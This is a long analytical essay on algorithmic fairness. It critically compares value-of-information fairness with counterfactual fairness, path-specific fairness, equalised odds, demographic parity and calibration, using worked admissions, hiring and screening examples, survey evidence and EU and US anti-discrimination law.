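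Di Bello and Gong (2023), in *Informational richness and its impact on algorithmic fairness*, make a broader case for collecting more information. They simulated people with 20 attributes, eight of which were distributed differently in two groups, and fitted models that used anywhere from none to all 20. With plenty of training data, using more attributes made predictions more accurate and brought the groups closer to *predictive parity*, under which a positive prediction is equally likely to be right in each group. Differences in error rates between the groups rose and fell erratically, and disappeared only when the model used no attributes or predicted perfectly.

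Di Bello and Gong conclude that equal error rates deserve little weight, partly because an algorithm treats people with the same features alike, whatever their group. That reason doesn't apply to the college, which admits an applicant from group A with a grade of 2.5 but rejects one from group B with the same grade. Their simulation uses the same list of attributes for everyone, so it doesn't test what happens when those attributes are less informative about one group. They also warn that more attributes can make predictions worse when training data is scarce, which is a particular danger for a small group.

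### Who gets the second grade

A decision maker who wants more information may still collect it about the wrong people. Suppose the college can buy a second grade for everyone in one group, with the same error variance as that group's first grade. The table shows how much the second grade would be worth per person in the chosen group.

| | Second grade in group A | Second grade in group B |
|---|---|---|
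| College free to set its admission rates | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| College must admit both groups at the same rate | 0.014 | 0.017 |

An unconstrained college would spend the money on group A, which it already knows better. Near the cut-off, a second grade is worth the same in both groups, but more members of group A are near it because the college's estimates of their ability are more spread out. A college that has to admit both groups at the same rate would spend the money on group B instead. This gives demographic parity an advantage beyond its effect on a single year's admissions.

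Cai and colleagues' approach would select individuals for a second grade rather than a whole group. If a second grade cost 0.05, it would be worth collecting for anyone whose expected ability was between about 0.68 and 1.32, which would be 14% of group A and 11% of group B. Di Bello and Gong worry that checking only certain groups could increase the surveillance of communities that are already marginalised, and a rule based on closeness to the cut-off reduces that risk. But the information about group B would still be less reliable than the information about group A, so a college that wanted to close the gap would have to collect more about group B.

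## Verdicts of other fairness criteria on the same kind of cases

Jørgensen and colleagues defend their criterion partly by comparing it with others. They argue that in several invented cases a rival criterion forbids a sensible decision rule or permits an objectionable one, and that judging the utility function avoids the mistake. Some of these arguments are much better than others, and the utility-based test also has a few of the same failures.

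### Counterfactual fairness when grades depend on luck

Counterfactual fairness compares the decision about each person with the decision they would have received in another group. Nilforoshan and colleagues write it as:

E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

X is everything the decision maker observes, including the person's group. D is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection, so its average is the chance of admission. D(a′) is the decision the person would have received if their group had been a′.

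Suppose luck also affects the grades in the college example with biased teachers:

grade = ability + α × S + luck

Ability and luck are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. Each person's luck in their actual group differs from the luck they would have had in the other group. The college can still subtract the teachers' bias from each grade and admit everyone whose corrected grade is at least 0. This rule admits half of each group and brings the college about 0.28 per applicant. It is VoI-fair if ability is essential.

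Jørgensen and colleagues show that counterfactual fairness forbids this rule. The criterion allows only rules that ignore both grade and group: admitting everyone, admitting no one, or giving everyone the same chance of admission. The college gains 0 on average under each of these rules.

The proof applies a result of Nilforoshan and colleagues, and the idea behind it is simple:

1. Find the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Suppose it is 90% and they belong to group A.
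2. In group B, these applicants could have had any grade. Counterfactual fairness requires their average chance over all those grades to be 90% as well.
3. Nobody's chance is above 90%, so the average can be 90% only if every grade in group B gives a 90% chance.
4. Anyone else in group A would therefore have had a 90% chance in group B, so they must have a 90% chance already.

If a person's luck in one group is unrelated to their luck in the other, the corrected cut-off would give a third of applicants a different decision in the other group. But a third would also get a different decision if they stayed in their own group and their luck were drawn again, so the criterion treats ordinary luck as an effect of group membership.

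The corrected cut-off would be counterfactually fair if people would have had the same luck in either group, because changing someone's group would then shift their grade by exactly 2α. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception but expect such constant shifts to be rare in practice.

The reply also shows that whether counterfactual fairness accepts the rule depends on whether applicants' luck would have been the same in the other group. No data can show this, because nobody takes an exam as a member of both groups, and the answer changes nobody's actual grade or ability. The defender could tolerate small deviations. If the two values of luck had a correlation of 0.999, for example, only about 1% of applicants would get a different decision in the other group. But nobody can observe that correlation either, whereas the value of information doesn't depend on it.

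This is the best argument against a rival criterion, but it doesn't count against constraints on decision rules in general. The corrected cut-off satisfies demographic parity, and also equalised odds if ability is the relevant outcome.

### Rules that every member of the committee would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a broader result about college admissions. They imagine a committee whose members all want more graduates and more students from an underrepresented group, but disagree about how much weight to give each. A rule is *strongly Pareto dominated* if there is another rule within the limit on places that every member prefers.

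They show that this is true of nearly all rules that satisfy counterfactual fairness, its path-specific variants, or equalised odds when the outcome is whether an applicant would graduate if admitted. The theorem holds for "almost every" distribution of applicants. The exceptions require a coincidence as exact as two heights agreeing to infinitely many decimal places.

Equalised odds needs such a coincidence because the college must meet three conditions by choosing only two numbers. An undominated rule has one cut-off for each of the two groups. The number of places and equal admission rates among future graduates together determine both cut-offs. Equal admission rates among future non-graduates are the third condition, and the college has nothing left to adjust to meet it.

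In a simulation of 100,000 college applicants, race influences educational opportunities, which influence preparation and test scores. Counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability, even though another rule would produce more graduates and admit more of the underrepresented group. If the college also recorded age, and race had no influence on age, the criterion would let it base admissions on age but still not on test scores.

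Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same pattern in a later simulation with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. They extended the argument to decisions without a limit on places, using survey data on about 15,000 American adults. In their example, doctors screen everyone whose risk of diabetes is at least 1.5%. They therefore screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, because a larger share of Asian Americans are at risk.

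Screening 75% of each group would require a threshold of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would have a test that wasn't worthwhile. Even among people without diabetes, the original threshold leads to screening 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every pair of risk distributions, the best threshold violates demographic parity and produces unequal rates of unnecessary screening.

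If having diabetes is the essential feature, the utility function in this example passes the test, and the VoI-fair rule is to use race and screen everyone whose risk is above 1.5%. The utility-based test therefore gives the same verdict as the critics of equal screening rates.

The theorem about dominated rules doesn't cover demographic parity, which imposes only one condition. A college with two cut-offs can satisfy demographic parity without using a dominated rule. Defenders of the other criteria can object that dominance depends on what the committee values. Someone who thinks unequal schooling makes graduation a poor measure of merit need not accept the number of graduates as a goal. The objection is fair against the theorem in general, but it only weakly defends a lottery that admits fewer disadvantaged students than an available alternative.

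The utility-based test doesn't always avoid dominated rules either. The college repair that penalises each majority student and the hospital repair that subtracts the bias from evaluations are both undominated. But the closest fair function for the hospital gives more weight to recovery rates, so it ranks doctors within each group differently from the original score. The hospital could do better by the original measure if it hired the same number from each group but chose the people with the highest original predicted scores. Jørgensen and colleagues could reply that the hospital should no longer accept that measure, but defenders of the other criteria give the same reply.

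### Predicting leave without being influenced by it

In the parental leave case, causal criteria seem too permissive. Leave comes after the application, and Jørgensen and colleagues assume that it doesn't influence the application material. Changing whether someone will take leave would therefore not change their application material or any decision based on it. So every rule that uses only this material is counterfactually fair with respect to leave, including one that rejects anyone whose age, gender or CV gap suggests that they are likely to take leave.

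Defenders of counterfactual fairness could choose a different protected attribute. If gender influences both the file and the chance of leave, then rejecting applicants because their files suggest they are women is counterfactually unfair with respect to gender. But this doesn't protect a person whose file suggests leave for a reason unrelated to gender. Defenders could instead choose an existing plan to have children, which may already have shaped the file. That is a better answer, but the criterion can detect the problem only after an analyst has noticed it and redrawn the causal diagram.

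Equalised odds can detect the problem without a diagram. If the relevant outcome is quality of work, it requires that equally good applicants have the same chance of a job whether or not they will take leave. An employer who successfully predicts leave in order to avoid it will violate this requirement.

The utility-based test also detects it, but only at some hiring costs. At a cost of 50, the employer's original utility function passes. Yet if an applicant, judging by their file, is equally likely to be of quality 1 or quality 2, the employer expects −5 from hiring them if they will take leave and 10 if they won't. The employer therefore has a strong reason to predict leave, which neither counterfactual fairness nor the utility-based test detects. This employer would fail the stricter requirement suggested earlier, that equally good applicants have the same expected value with or without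 leave.

### Fair and unfair paths in medical hiring

*Path-specific fairness* allows the protected attribute to influence a decision by some routes but not others. An analyst draws the causal diagram and marks the unfair paths, written Π. The requirement is:

E[D(a′ along Π) | W] = E[D | W]

To calculate the left side, the analyst changes the person's group to a′ but passes the change along only the unfair paths. Everything on the other paths keeps its actual value. W contains the features on which the two sides must agree. If W contains everything the decision maker observes and every path is unfair, the criterion is counterfactual fairness.

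For the hospital whose staff favour one group, the direct path from group to decision is unfair, and so is the path through the interviewers' impression. The path through medical qualifications is fair. With the first set of numbers and the bias subtracted, the hospital hires a doctor if:

24 × qualifications + 15 × impression − 15 × S ≥ 0

Changing S from 1 to −1 along the unfair paths lowers the impression by 2, which removes 30 points. It also turns a 15-point deduction into a 15-point bonus, which adds 30 points. The total stays the same, so the rule satisfies path-specific fairness, and the two approaches agree in this case.

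Jørgensen and colleagues then change the example in three ways. In the first, the interviewers are unbiased, but the impression each doctor makes is random and would have been drawn again if the doctor had belonged to the other group. The original utility function now passes the utility-based test. However, the best rule under that function violates path-specific fairness, because a doctor with a lucky interview might have had an unlucky one in the other group. The results of Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that, to satisfy path-specific fairness, the hospital would have to ignore interviews and use only qualifications, although the formal proof covers only discrete variables.

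This is the same problem with luck as in the college example, but defenders can answer it better here by using the *interventional* version of path-specific fairness, which compares average hiring rates instead of each person's own chances. When interviewers are unbiased, changing group along the unfair paths doesn't change the average, so the hospital may use the interviews. Ignoring the interviews also lowers the average score per applicant only slightly in this example, from about 24.5 to 24.2.

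Path-specific fairness seems too lax in the second variation, where group membership no longer influences the interviewers' impression but a third factor influences both. For example, interviewers might favour a certain accent, and the region where people grew up might influence both their accent and their religion, which is the protected attribute. The statistics stay the same as in the original example, but the only unfair path is now the direct one from religion to the decision. The original biased rule doesn't use religion directly, so it passes, although it still hires only 1.3% of the disfavoured group.

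A defender can say that interviewers who favour an accent are doing something different from interviewers who dislike a religion. That difference may matter when deciding whom to blame, but it matters less to an applicant who has the same small chance of a job in either case. The utility-based test treats the two cases alike. The test uses only the statistical relation between group and score, so it doesn't have to define what changing someone's race or religion would mean. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes avoid that difficulty by changing how a decision maker perceives race, for instance through the name on an application.

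In the third variation, the hospital can't see qualifications and knows only each doctor's group and interview impression. Group membership can now both correct the interviewers' bias and predict recovery rates, which differ between the groups. Both uses run along the same direct path, and path-specific fairness can't allow part of the influence along a path and forbid the rest. Jørgensen and colleagues think it is intuitively right to use group membership for both purposes, as the VoI-fair rule does.

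With the bias subtracted, a doctor's expected score is 15 × impression + 33 × S. The hospital hires members of the favoured group with an impression of at least −2.2 and members of the other group with an impression of at least 2.2. If both paths are unfair, the best rule that path-specific fairness permits is to hire everyone whose impression is above their group's average.

| Rule | Favoured group hired | Other group hired | Average score per applicant |
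|---|---|---|---|
| VoI-fair | 99.9% | 0.07% | 24 |
| Path-specific | 50% | 50% | 6 |

The VoI-fair rule is almost the same as hiring by group, because the hospital has no individual evidence of medical skill. A doctor from the second group with an excellent recovery rate has almost no chance of a job. Path-specific fairness gives that doctor an even chance, but patient recovery is much worse. People may reasonably disagree about which rule is better, and this example doesn't clearly favour the utility-based test.

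### A college that rewards group membership alone

The case against equalised odds starts with an openly prejudiced college that sees each applicant's ability and group. The two groups are equally large and both have a mean ability of 0, but the variance of ability is 1 in group 1 and 2 in group 0. The utility of admitting someone is 0.5 if they belong to group 1 and −0.5 if they belong to group 0, whatever their ability.

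Jørgensen and colleagues suppose that someone tries to restrain this college with equalised odds, taking ability as the relevant outcome. Equally able applicants must then have the same chance of admission, so the college can no longer use group membership directly. But it can use ability as a proxy, by admitting people at the levels of ability that are more common in group 1. Comparing the two normal distributions shows which levels these are:

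1. Ability a is more common in group 1 if e^(−a²/2) > e^(−a²/4) / √2.
2. Rearranging gives e^(a²/4) < √2.
3. Taking logarithms gives a² < 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.
4. The college therefore admits people with ability between −1.18 and 1.18.

This rule is not a sensible way to admit students. It admits 76% of group 1 and 59% of group 0, and it rejects everyone with an ability above 1.18, who make up 12% of group 1 and 20% of group 0.

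The same college would behave as follows under other constraints:

| Constraint | Best rule for the college | Its gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Admit all of group 1 and none of group 0 | 0.25 |
| Equalised odds | Admit ability between −1.18 and 1.18 | 0.04 |
| Not seeing group membership | Admit ability between −1.18 and 1.18 | 0.04 |
| Demographic parity | Any rule with equal admission rates | 0 |
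| Counterfactual fairness | Any rule that ignores ability and group | 0 |

Equalised odds removes about five-sixths of what the college gains from its prejudice. Demographic parity removes all of it, but leaves the college indifferent between admitting the ablest applicants and the least able. The figures for counterfactual fairness assume that each person's ability, had they belonged to the other group, would have been a separate random draw. None of these constraints can make the college want able students, because its utility function does not reward ability. The example is therefore good evidence against maximising a bigoted utility function under a constraint, but weak evidence against equalised odds in particular.

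People who propose equalised odds usually have a better objective in mind. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, calls the criterion *separation* and adopts it because it rules out unjustified differences in errors between groups while still allowing perfect prediction. Xu measures a prediction's usefulness by how much information it carries about the true outcome. If the college in this example valued ability, it could admit everyone with an ability above 0 and satisfy equalised odds without sacrificing its objective.

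Equalised odds has a drawback when predictions are imperfect, but some people would gladly accept it. Xu studies cases where the inputs other than group membership are related to it only through the true outcome, and every outcome is possible in every group. In these cases, a prediction that satisfies equalised odds cannot carry more information about the outcome than the best prediction that ignores group membership.

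Phelps's employer sets a higher bar for the group with lower average productivity. If the employer's test is equally accurate for both groups, equalised odds forbids the higher bar and allows a single cut-off for everyone. The utility-based test permits the higher bar if productivity is essential, so equalised odds gives applicants from that group more protection in this case.

### The same bad rule under a fair utility function

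The utility-based test does identify the bigoted college's utility function as unfair. If ability is essential, a college that already knows ability would gain about 0.21 per applicant from learning group membership, so the function fails. But passing the test doesn't prevent the bad rule. Consider this replacement:

utility of admission = chance that someone of this ability belongs to group 1 − 0.5

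This function depends only on ability and the decision, so it passes. The best rule under it is again to admit people with ability between −1.18 and 1.18.

The repair method can also produce the replacement. If we look for the function closest to the original that gives equally able people the same expected value whatever their group, we get the original utility averaged over everyone at each level of ability. The repair would therefore lead to the same rule that Jørgensen and colleagues use as an argument against equalised odds.

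Without the requirement of equal expected value, the result is worse. If rejection keeps a utility of 0, the smallest change that makes the original function pass raises the utility of admission from −0.5 to 0 for members of group 0 with ability between −1.18 and 1.18, and lowers it from 0.5 to 0 for members of group 1 outside that range. Admitting all of group 1 and none of group 0, which is what the bigoted college wanted in the first place, then ties for the best rule. This rule meets the formal definition of VoI-fair because group membership is the only input it uses and adds value on its own.

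Jørgensen and colleagues advise reconsidering the original utility function. This advice is right for this college, which should discard that function instead of repairing it. Defenders of equalised odds can give the same advice.

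## How much weight the intuitive verdicts can bear

Most arguments about whether to prefer value of information fairness to rival criteria end with an intuitive judgment that a decision rule is fair or unfair. Those judgments are the main evidence for the criterion, so the case for it depends on how far we can trust them.

### Intuition as the final judge

Jørgensen and colleagues treat human intuition as the final test of a definition of fairness. If a definition leads to a rule that seems less fair than another, they count this as evidence against the definition. By "intuitively fair" they mean morally appropriate within the thought experiment, so readers have to accept the stated facts, for instance that two groups are equally able, even if they would doubt them in real life.

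Philosophers call this method *reflective equilibrium*, John Rawls's name for it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with general principles and judgements about particular cases, revise whichever we are less sure of when they conflict, and continue until they fit together. For example, counterfactual fairness forbids a college to correct biased grades if luck also affects them. Most people are probably surer that the correction is acceptable than that the principle is right, so they give up the principle.

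Rawls didn't count judgements as evidence if people made them hesitantly or had little confidence in them. By that standard, the cases where Jørgensen and colleagues say they are unsure can do little to support or refute their criterion.

The three authors chose the dozen or so examples themselves and did not survey anyone. This hardly matters when the verdict is obvious, as with the college that rejects everyone whose ability is above 1.18. It matters more for the hospital that can't see qualifications and uses group membership to predict recovery rates. The authors find the hospital's policy intuitively right, but they judged it from a causal diagram without working out whom the hospital would hire. It would hire almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other, and many people who knew that would probably disagree.

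### A stronger claim in the 2026 text

In the March 2025 text, Jørgensen and colleagues say they know of no intuitively fair rule that their criterion forbids. They add that when their criterion recommends a rule that seems unfair, no existing criterion identifies a fair one. In the abstract of the 2026 text, they make the stronger claim that no realizable rule (one that needs only the usable inputs) is fair in such cases. The body of the 2026 text keeps the weaker wording.

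The new claim implies the old one, because no criterion can find a fair rule if none exists. It is also easier to refute, since a critic can propose any fair rule and doesn't have to show that an established criterion leads to it. But if the new claim is true, it is a better defence of the criterion, because the lack of a fair rule is then due entirely to the data.

The idea isn't completely new, since an appendix to the 2025 text already lists four examples as cases where no realizable rule can be considered fair. Their remarks on the individual examples are more cautious:

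| Example | Their remarks on the available rules | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring by hair length | Fair decisions seem impossible | Equal lottery |
| Biased grade, group unknown | No rule seems acceptable | Equal lottery |
| Grades that conceal who is able | Unclear which rule is fairest | Coin toss for the affected group |
| Noisier grades in one group | Unclear whether a better rule exists | Equal admission rates |

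They could be unsure, without contradiction, which of several unfair rules is the least unfair. But to know that no rule is fair, they would need a confident verdict on every alternative, which they don't have for the last two examples.

Those two examples also give some reason to doubt the older claim. Tossing a coin for people with misleading grades gives both groups the same admission rate, which satisfies demographic parity, and the college loses nothing on average. The college also loses little by admitting both groups at equal rates when one group's grades are noisier. Anyone who finds either rule fair has a case where an existing criterion permits a fair rule and the recommended rule seems unfair.

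Jørgensen and colleagues can reply that demographic parity permits many other rules, including some terrible ones, so it doesn't "find" the fair one. This is a reasonable defence of the older claim, but it doesn't support the new one.

Their own method compares rules with each other, so even if no rule were fair, it would still count against a criterion that recommends a rule when a better one is available, just as a doctor with only imperfect treatments can still choose the wrong one.

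### Changing the essential features until the verdict looks right

A critic could also object that intuitions about unfairness are never allowed to count against the criterion. If the recommended rule seems unfair, Jørgensen and colleagues advise the decision maker to reconsider the essential features, F, or the original utility function, or to collect better data.

A verdict can influence the choice of F, as the simulated college shows. Jørgensen and colleagues first take graduation as the essential feature, then ask what would happen if the college had no résumé scores. Among applicants with equal test scores, those from the minority are less likely to graduate, so the best rule would require a higher test score from them, by about 0.44 points according to the simulation's equations. Jørgensen and colleagues say that people may find the incentive to use such a rule unfair, and they make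 the test score essential instead to avoid it.

One reply to the charge of circularity appeals to reflective equilibrium. In every part of ethics, people revise principles after considering cases, and nobody calls it circular to abandon a principle because its consequences are unacceptable. Revising F would be circular only if nothing prevented us from changing it for one awkward case and changing it back for the next.

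Changing F has a drawback if people keep to their choice. Once the college treats the test score as essential, then when it does have résumés, it has to reject some majority applicants who are more likely to graduate than some of the minority applicants it admits. Someone who finds that worse than the original problem has a reason to treat graduation as essential again. Similarly, an employer who drops strength from the essential features has to accept hiring the weaker of two applicants even after buying an accurate strength test.

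The paper doesn't apply this discipline consistently, because it discusses the choice of F one example at a time. It also gives a reason for using charge degree in the COMPAS adjustment but doesn't discuss whether the same reason would cover prior offences.

To produce a convincing counterexample, a critic would have to:

- settle F before anyone calculates the resulting rule, for reasons that don't depend on the result
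- compare the recommended rule with another rule that uses the same inputs
- rely on a verdict that people hold with confidence after they have seen the numbers
- show that no other defensible choice of F gives acceptable verdicts in this case and in closely related ones

The hair-length case, combined with the accurate strength test, comes close to being a counterexample. No choice of F lets the employer use measured strength but forbids it to guess strength from a proxy for sex, so anyone who is confident that using the measurement is fair and guessing is unfair has a counterexample. The possibility of such a case is also the best answer to the charge of circularity, because a criterion that could fit any set of verdicts would fit these too.

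Jørgensen and colleagues would dispute the verdict on hair length, because a lottery gives more jobs to people who aren't strong enough. The coin toss for people with misleading grades is harder for them to dismiss. If that coin toss is fair, their formal definition of a VoI-fair rule excludes a fair rule.

### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden tries to test fairness criteria with a case whose verdict nobody would dispute. He imagines that each person receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label, reports that number as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

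The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other method predicts better. Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair, then chooses the coins so that it violates nearly every statistical criterion. In the table, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
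| People predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails people wrongly predicted heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads people wrongly predicted tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, although heads is equally common in both rooms. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair and so harder to predict. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups, since a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room.

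The rule that reads the labels also satisfies value of information (VoI) fairness if the utility function rewards accurate predictions and the coin's label is the essential feature. Someone who knows the label gains nothing from learning the room, so the utility function passes the test. The result is the same if the outcome of the toss is the essential feature.

Hedden needs only one case, because a criterion that a perfectly fair algorithm violates can't be a necessary condition of fairness. He accepts that the case is unrealistic. Its groups are rooms, which have no history of oppression and don't influence people's coins the way race or sex can influence people's lives. But he thinks removing those complications makes the verdict clearer. He also limits his conclusion to predictions, and accepts that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision.

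A footnote describes a variation in which the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. Only predictions that use the room can be calibrated in both rooms. If fairness can't require both calibration and ignoring the room, Hedden would rather give up the second requirement. A VoI-fair prediction would also use the room if the outcome is essential. Using the room seems harmless, but many people would object to using sex in the same way to decide who gets a job.

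### Replies to the coins case

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label is information about that coin, whereas a prediction that someone will reoffend or default is usually based on how other, similar people have behaved. So even if fairness doesn't require a criterion for coins, it might still require it for people.

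This reply weakens the inference from coins to courts, but its defenders still have to say which criterion is necessary for predictions about people, and why. The reply also applies to Jørgensen and colleagues' example, in which an employer learns about an applicant's strength from other people with similar hair. The verdict on that case is much less clear than the one on coins.

Other critics dispute calibration, the criterion that Hedden did not reject. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, analyse hypothetical decisions and conclude that violating calibration between groups is discriminatory in some of them but not in others. Passing one thought experiment is therefore weak evidence that a criterion is right,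 and this applies to value of information fairness as well as to calibration.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, makes a deeper objection to a common defense of calibration, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. This is the *reference class problem*, the question of which group's statistics should determine the probability for one individual.

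Hu illustrates it with car drivers, adapting an example by Benjamin Eva. There are four equally large groups:

| Driver | Risk score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 10% | 2.5% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 5% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 1.25% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |

The scores are all too high, but a score of 10% corresponds to the same average risk, 3.75%, among young and old drivers. In that weaker sense the scores are calibrated by age. But among drivers with bad credit, the same score corresponds to a risk of 5% for the young and 3.75% for the old. An old driver with bad credit could complain about being treated like a riskier young one, and calibration by age wouldn't answer that complaint. Hu points out that only perfect predictions can be calibrated for every possible group.

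The value of information has the same weakness. Suppose someone wants to predict accidents as accurately as possible. Learning a driver's age is worth nothing to them if they know only the risk score, but it has value if they also know the driver's credit. An analyst has to choose both the protected attribute and the features the person already knows, and a different choice can reverse the result.

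Hu traces the mistake about calibration partly to the habit of theorising from stylised cases. An example with two rooms or two groups fixes in advance which groups matter, so people are unlikely to ask which ones do. Nearly all the thought experiments of Jørgensen and colleagues have a single protected attribute with two values. As Hedden says, such cases can still refute a rival criterion that is supposed to hold everywhere. But finding no counterexample in a dozen of them provides little evidence about decisions where sex, race, age and parental status interact.

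### Asking people about blind algorithms

Surveys can at least show whether other people share a verdict. For *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers ran three experiments between July and September 2020 on whether risk scores for criminal defendants should take account of race or gender. The main one had 1,009 participants, representative of the US population by sex, age and ethnicity. The other two had 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers.

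Participants in the main experiment read that judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and that an algorithm could help by predicting risk. Half of them considered race and half considered gender. They then chose between a tool that ignored the characteristic and one that used it, after receiving one of three kinds of information:

- nothing further
- a short passage in which experts argued that ignoring the characteristic could harm Black or female defendants
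- the results of a study, hypothetical for most of them, which gave the share of each group that the two tools would release

Without further information, 90% of respondents preferred the tool that ignored race, and 76% strongly preferred it. 65% preferred the tool that ignored gender. Many gave moral reasons and described the use of race as plainly wrong.

The passage raised average support considerably, to around zero on a scale from −3 (a strong preference for ignoring the characteristic) to 3 (a strong preference for using it). The shift was clear for race (p < 0.001) but only just statistically significant for gender (p = 0.048). Computer scientists and lawyers responded much like everyone else.

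The passage about race closely resembles the case of the biased grade. According to the passage, police often arrest Black men for minor violations and let white men go, so three earlier arrests indicate less danger in a Black defendant than in a white one. An algorithm that knows a defendant's race can allow for this, just as a college that knows an applicant's group can correct for the teachers' bias. Jørgensen and colleagues think such a correction may be intuitively right. Most Americans in the survey initially disagreed, but respondents were about evenly divided after reading an argument for correcting.

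That division could overstate the support for such a correction. Participants read only one side of the argument, backed by experts, during a summer of nationwide protests about policing. The group that received no information and the group that read the passage each had only about 120 people, split between questions about race and questions about gender. On the other hand, a first reaction to a question about race and crime may not be a considered judgement in Rawls's sense. Many people seem to have assumed that using race would put more Black defendants in jail. Participants who were told that the tool would release fewer Black defendants than the blind one gave almost the same answers as those who were told nothing.

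Support for the tool that used race or gender also rose with the share of Black or female defendants it released, which ranged from 30% to 70% depending on the version. The blind tool always released 50% of each group. But the release figures never raised support for using race as much as the passage did. Nyarko and colleagues suspect that the passage's examples were easier to relate to. The passage may also have been more persuasive because it explained why the blind tool would misjudge people, and many of those who changed their minds mentioned better predictions.

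Participants' support depended on which group would benefit, and the value of information doesn't measure that. If the survey reflects common intuitions, the criterion leaves out something people care about.

Nyarko and colleagues also asked participants which of two reasons for ignoring race or gender was closer to their own: that it is wrong to categorise people in this way, or that doing so could put Black or female defendants at a disadvantage. Among those who had received no other information, 25% chose the second reason. The passage had the largest effect on the answers of people who gave that reason, but it also made the others more willing to use race. For many people, then, ignoring race is a way to protect a group and not an absolute rule.

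In other surveys, opinions also depend on the question. Nyarko and colleagues cite one in which 21% of 100 online workers thought it fair to use race in such a tool, and 42% thought so if it made the predictions more accurate. For gender, the shares were 26% and 55%. In their 2026 survey, Bosri and colleagues asked people to weigh accuracy against bias. The survey by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues about rides to court came closer to asking what a decision maker should maximise.

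To test the criterion directly, researchers could ask people to choose the essential features for a job or a college place before seeing any results. The same people would then compare the rule the criterion recommends with alternatives such as a lottery or equal admission rates, knowing how many people each rule would help and harm. If most of them stood by their choice of features but rejected the recommended rule, the criterion would have a real problem.

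### What the law allows

Legal rules can also conflict with the verdicts of Jørgensen and colleagues. They describe the original utility function in the parental leave case as "arguably" incompatible with EU law, and they are right to hedge. The provision they quote, from Directive 2019/1158, protects workers who "have applied for, or have taken" leave, but their employer is predicting the future leave of people it hasn't hired. EU sex discrimination law covers part of this gap. In the *Dekker* case of 1990, the European Court of Justice held that an employer who refuses to hire a woman because of the cost of her absence during pregnancy directly discriminates on the basis of sex.

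Testing or repairing a utility function requires data on the protected attribute. The EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026, lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This helps a hospital measure how far colleagues' evaluations favour one group. The Act doesn't by itself permit the hospital to adjust applicants' scores by group, which equality law governs. Sex and parental leave aren't on the EU's list of specially protected data, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

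American law is more restrictive about using the attribute in the decision itself. This is called *disparate treatment*, and a good purpose is often no defence. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. If the protected attribute were race, a college that subtracted 0.07 for every majority applicant would almost certainly lose in court. Since 1991, federal employment law has prohibited adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that members of majority groups can bring discrimination claims on the same terms as anyone else.

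A public authority that uses race in criminal risk scores has to show that this is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which would be very difficult for the COMPAS adjustment. Courts apply a less demanding test to sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of gender in COMPAS to make predictions more accurate, but it considered only due process and didn't decide whether this violated equal protection.

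An American college could lawfully adopt a utility function that counts only ability, since such a function doesn't include race. But it couldn't use each applicant's race to correct grades for teachers' bias, even though the VoI-fair rule requires this. It would have to find other evidence of ability or use the uncorrected grades.
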